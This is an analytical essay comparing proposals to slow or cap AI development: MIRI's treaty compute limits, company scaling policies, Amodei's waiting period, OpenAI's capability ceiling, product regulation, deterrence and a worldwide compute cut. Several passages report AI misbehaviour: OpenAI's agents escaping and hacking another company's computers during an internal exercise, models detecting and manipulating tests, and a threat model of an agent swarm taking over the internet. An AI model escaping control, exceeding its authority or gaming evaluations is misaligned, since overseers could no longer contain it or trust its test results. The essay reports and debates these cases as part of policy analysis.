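MIRI's plan is the most detailed and the strictest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only with the approval of on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could keep modifying existing models, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training (post-training).

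| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer discloses safety information and reports incidents | 289 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces risks | 29 days |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, or either alternative test | Training stops unless safety is guaranteed | 29 days |
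| MIRI, new models | 10^24 FLOP | Training stops | 3 days |
| MIRI, existing models | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Further training stops | 7 hours |
| MIRI, monitored runs | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | 42 minutes |

The treaty avoids some of the Sanders-Casar bill's trouble in defining superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would not have to prove that a system meets this definition, because the treaty treats any unauthorized training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

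### Chips, inspections and force

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all private individuals but cover every supercomputer. Private companies could still own the chips. Inspectors would check that the facilities were running existing models or doing other permitted work, and any facility they could not verify would have to shut down.

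A country that suspected cheating could ask for a short-notice inspection, and the accused country would have five days to answer. Penalties would begin with trade restrictions and visa bans. In extreme cases the treaty would authorize narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities where people are trying to build superintelligence, including facilities in countries that never signed. A government could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others would be allowed to act to ensure that it left without the means to build superintelligence.

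A compute limit is hardest to enforce on small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100s, but MIRI admits that a limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. A thousand hidden H100s, which would cost about $30 million at MIRI's prices, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. At that size, enforcement would depend more on sales records, informants and interviews with technicians than on satellites.

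A higher cap would be easier to police, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but the forum post *AI breakout time* gives a reason to prefer a low one. Existing models already speed up work on their successors, so progress over the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities should be faster than over the fifth before it. A cap just below the dangerous level would therefore leave other countries little time to react to a violation.

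### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Scher and colleagues respond at length to the objection that a less burdensome plan would be enough. They argue that better algorithms can make up for missing compute. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below a single chip in three years. In about four years, it would reach the level of a home computer. No government could inspect every home computer, and Scher and colleagues don't think any government should.

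Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The treaty therefore bans or controls research on better training methods for general AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips and ways to make them. These provisions would also limit the overhang that builds up during a pause.

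On this view, waiting for a clearer danger would make limits harder to enforce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch what people do with small clusters everywhere. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival state, because its owner cannot prove that no copies remain. A pause in one country would soon fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

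Under the treaty, people could still legally use existing chatbots. The treaty encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and robots for specific tasks, and its technical body could permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine. Scher and colleagues hope that the research restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. That hope is hard to reconcile with the limits on chip design and manufacture, because faster chips are also used for weather forecasting and physics. For general AI, the treaty amounts to broad restraint, since it aims to hold capabilities below the frontier, possibly for decades.

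The treaty's permission to run existing models also depends on those models being safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running them did not obviously bring superintelligence closer. That is less clear now. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. If existing models can do much of the research that the treaty forbids people to do, the treaty would need to require monitoring of how people run them, which MIRI warns is far more invasive than monitoring training.

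### How quickly a fixed threshold loosens

Many of these proposals rely on an older estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a fixed compute limit would then allow models as capable as those that once needed ten times the limit.

Newer estimates mostly show faster progress, but they are very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A fixed compute limit would then loosen by a factor of ten in 12 months, or in 40 months at the low end of Ho's range and seven at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches 60× by averaging across capability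 levels, but its median is 16×. All of these figures are shaky because few models have known training compute and because developers can train models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers with an older design and finds that their advantage grows with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most measured algorithmic progress follows this pattern, it came largely from building bigger models, and a cap on training compute would slow it. However, the experiments were small, and applying their result to real models requires a long extrapolation.

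There is also evidence against relying on a cap alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) looks at how much compute researchers needed to develop the methods used in leading open models, and finds that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of those methods. Ho also suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress. MIRI's inspectors would have some control over data improvements, because the treaty requires approval for methods of selecting and generating data in monitored runs.

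### Copying a large model and running a small one longer

Distillation also weakens compute thresholds. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Ho gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A distilled model could therefore come close to the frontier while staying under the EU's threshold. But distillation mainly helps developers catch up to the best model they can copy, not surpass it, so it is a bigger problem for a rule meant to cover every dangerous model than for a halt meant to keep anyone from building a stronger one.

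Developers can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. It suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model works longer on each answer. Such a model would fall below the EU's threshold and exactly at MIRI's. OpenAI has already moved some way in this direction. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training a smaller model.

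*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in running compute would offset a hundredfold cut in training compute. This would describe a model's abilities better, but regulators would lose much of what made compute attractive to them, which is that the total is final once training ends. Even years after a model's release, a customer can decide to run it for longer. Barnett thinks the gap may be tolerable under a treaty like MIRI's, because dangerous amounts of running compute may need large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway.

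### Filters and caps

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If governments use thresholds at all, Hooker recommends that they adjust them to the models released each year and combine compute with other measures of risk.

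In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, regulators can check it from outside, and a threshold based on it leaves most small developers alone. Heim and Koessler advise against using compute by itself to decide what a developer must do about a risk.

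This defence fits the EU and California laws well. If their thresholds catch a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork, and evaluators can correct the mistake. The defence doesn't justify a ban, because a model just over the limit may never be built, and then no one can evaluate it. MIRI's case for a ban rests on the danger of setting the limit too high. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI sets the cap well below the frontier and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff. That argument will persuade people who already think the danger is close.

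The two uses also require opposite adjustments. A threshold meant to identify frontier models has to rise as developers build larger ones, or it will gradually cover ordinary products, while a cap meant to limit dangerous abilities has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to stay as strict, or to 10^22 at Ho's tenfold rate.

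The EU has faced pressure to raise its threshold, which the Commission can change without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to show that a model above the threshold should not be classed as systemic. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could restore the old cap even as algorithms kept improving.

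## Limits defined by warning signs, research practices or uses

An if-then commitment lets developers continue until a test finds a dangerous ability, then requires them to stop or add safeguards. In principle this leaves harmless systems unrestricted, whereas a compute cap stops a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. But the commitment depends on tests that work and on developers actually stopping when required.

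### Pausing when a test finds danger

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out what stopping would involve. Their scheme, which they developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as developing new biological weapons or finding flaws in software.
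2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers hear about the result and pause work on their own similar models. The news could come from the company itself or from an auditor who tests models for several companies.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
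5. Work resumes only when the developer has reached certain safety thresholds.

Notifying rivals is meant to solve a problem from Katja Grace's race game, where players act on their own estimates of the probability of disaster. A test result that everyone trusts could bring those estimates together, and if companies pause jointly, the one that finds the danger doesn't fall behind for reporting it. But competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme: voluntary pausing under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. They think a third party such as an auditor could ease the antitrust problem.

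They do not say how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar". Leading models have much in common in design and size, so a broad definition of similarity would pause work on all of them after one bad test, which is close to slowing AI progress overall. Under a narrow definition, rivals could carry on with models that probably have the same dangerous ability.

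### What companies now promise

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic wrote in the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could bring expensive safeguards or a pause.

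The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

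| If a model could... | Anthropic plans to... | Every frontier developer should... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep its existing safeguards or better ones | argue strongly that neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on threats | meet the same standard against well-funded attackers |
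| commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as the training of its successor | report on its abilities, monitoring and risk | argue strongly that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| replace all of the company's AI researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | research stronger security, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | also show that insiders and state-backed attackers cannot misuse it, and that it is unlikely to cause catastrophe on its own |

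Anthropic's own plans consist of safeguards and reports, not pauses, though it says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It has also committed to following the industry recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing so, which amounts to copying the other player in the middle range of Grace's game.

Other companies have also left themselves room to relax their rules. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model first, and objects that each company writes its own rules and grades its own compliance. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework in November covering the whole life cycle of its frontier models.

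Even an honest company can miss a danger, because a model can have a dangerous ability that its testers fail to draw out. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic also warns in its current policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

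Williams and Freund share the complaint about self-grading but defend the new policy on balance. They would rather have a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it went ahead. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, the power to request outside review of these reports. Their defence is reasonable if the policy is judged as a source of information, but weak if it is judged as a limit on development, because a company could report an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway.

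Williams and Freund added that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was doing so. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security also improve. He wants the law to hold every company to roughly the condition that Anthropic would no longer accept alone.

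### Slowing the use of AI to build AI

In September, Amodei had already called for slower capability gains, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. The agents did minimal damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

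Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. Nora Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic adopted at once. Coordination among democracies would come next, then worldwide coordination. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

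In the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first and believes that safe AI is possible. But he proposes a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

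Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The wait slows development by lengthening each turn of the self-improvement cycle. If a turn takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds 8% and a 60-day wait adds 33%. If automation cuts the turn to 30 days, the same waits add 47% and 200%. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, and people get time to study each model before it helps build the next. These percentages are upper limits, though, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one waits.

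Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a fuller model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls all of these figures highly uncertain. The estimated effect of the six-week training delay is only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

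So the wait alone cannot provide Amodei's extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He makes the deliberately optimistic assumption that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level. Even then, the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland welcomes the idea but would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects the alignment problem to take many years to solve, and America's lead over China is much shorter.

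Amodei's waiting period has an advantage over the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on models able to automate AI research. It allows models to have that ability and only forbids using it for capabilities research for a time, so customers could have the model at once and safety researchers could work with it. Somebody still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research aims at capabilities. The evaluators inside each company could check compliance, but only by watching what staff do with the model.

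### Limiting how far AI surpasses people

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They propose evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They would also require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes this principle in *People must remain in control of the future*.

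Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it gets. Unlike a waiting period, a ceiling forbids some levels of ability, however slowly developers approach them, so it requires a way to measure ability.

OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower number meaning better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it gives one in four, its perplexity is 4. The measure is precise, and companies can compare models with it if they use the same text and allow for different ways of splitting it into fragments. But it doesn't measure gains from further training on tasks or from letting a model reason for longer. It is also an odd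 way to compare AI with people, because even fairly small language models already predicted text better than humans did when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared them in 2022.

Altman says the ceiling can also rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems about right if the companies decide when the ceiling rises, but too harsh if an outside body does. Altman and Brockman have favored a narrow target since at least 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against holding technology far below superintelligence to similar standards, as The Decoder reported.

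### Regulating what people do with AI

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wants governments to regulate products that use AI rather than AI development. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot make every one of those products safe. Much of the EU's AI Act also regulates uses. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets rules for others, such as hiring. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued during the debate over California's SB 1047 that holding developers liable for what other people build with their technology would stop them developing it.

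If a system is dangerous before anyone deploys it, rules about products take effect too late. LeCun answered that no such system existed or was close to existing, and he compared regulating superintelligence to regulating transatlantic jet airliners in 1925. Ng likewise considers the extinction scenarios far too speculative to justify controls on research. OpenAI's escaped agents are a problem for both arguments because they hacked another company during an internal exercise, before any customer was involved. A law could treat internal testing as a use, but it would then be regulating development.

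In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the pause letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm that companies were already causing: exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. Some of this harm happens before deployment, when companies collect data and hire people to label it, so Gebru and her colleagues would regulate development as well as deployment, though they deny that an unreleased model is itself a danger.

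Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against drastic limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Against phishing, for example, they would rely more on email filters than on the model, which has no information about whether a persuasive message is for marketing or fraud.

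Narayanan and Kapoor also address the worry about undeployed systems. They argue that nobody would let an AI make important decisions before it had proved reliable in less critical work, so misbehavior should show up while the stakes are low. They add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with likely harms, such as inequality, that resemble those of earlier technologies.

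The OpenAI incident supports both sides to some extent. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, as proponents of resilience would expect. But the agents broke into another company's computers, which nobody had given them authority over. Slow adoption also offers little protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model to develop its successor the day training ends. Waiting periods address this internal use, which rules about products don't cover.

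### Sabotage and a worldwide compute cut

Two proposals are meant for a world where ordinary regulation has failed or looks too weak. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data center. Since every state knows this, none should make such a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading powers. This form of deterrence targets only destabilizing projects and, unlike MIRI's treaty, needs no agreement on where the limit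 lies.

That is also its weakness, because states may misjudge how far a rival has got. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show whether the model inside is about to automate AI research. A state that underestimates its rival acts too late, while one that overestimates it may attack a commercial data center and start an unnecessary war. Defenders of deterrence expect spies and hackers to supply the missing information. This is plausible for a large project with thousands of staff, but less so for a sudden improvement in algorithms that runs on chips the company already has.

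Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather strengthen society's defenses. Since 2023 he has promoted "defensive acceleration", speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. In January 2025 he added a fallback. If this and liability rules are not enough, the world's available computing power could be cut by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A cluster that could have reached the EU's threshold in 29 days would need 290 days with 90% of its chips switched off, and about eight years with 99% switched off.

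Buterin suggests building a control into industrial-scale AI chips so that they run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could keep its own chips running while everyone else's stopped. This addresses the fear of defection in the race game, but the restraint is broad because it would also stop medical models on the same hardware. It would also leave a large overhang when the signatures resumed. Manufacturers would have to install the controls years before an emergency, while governments still disagreed about whether one was coming.
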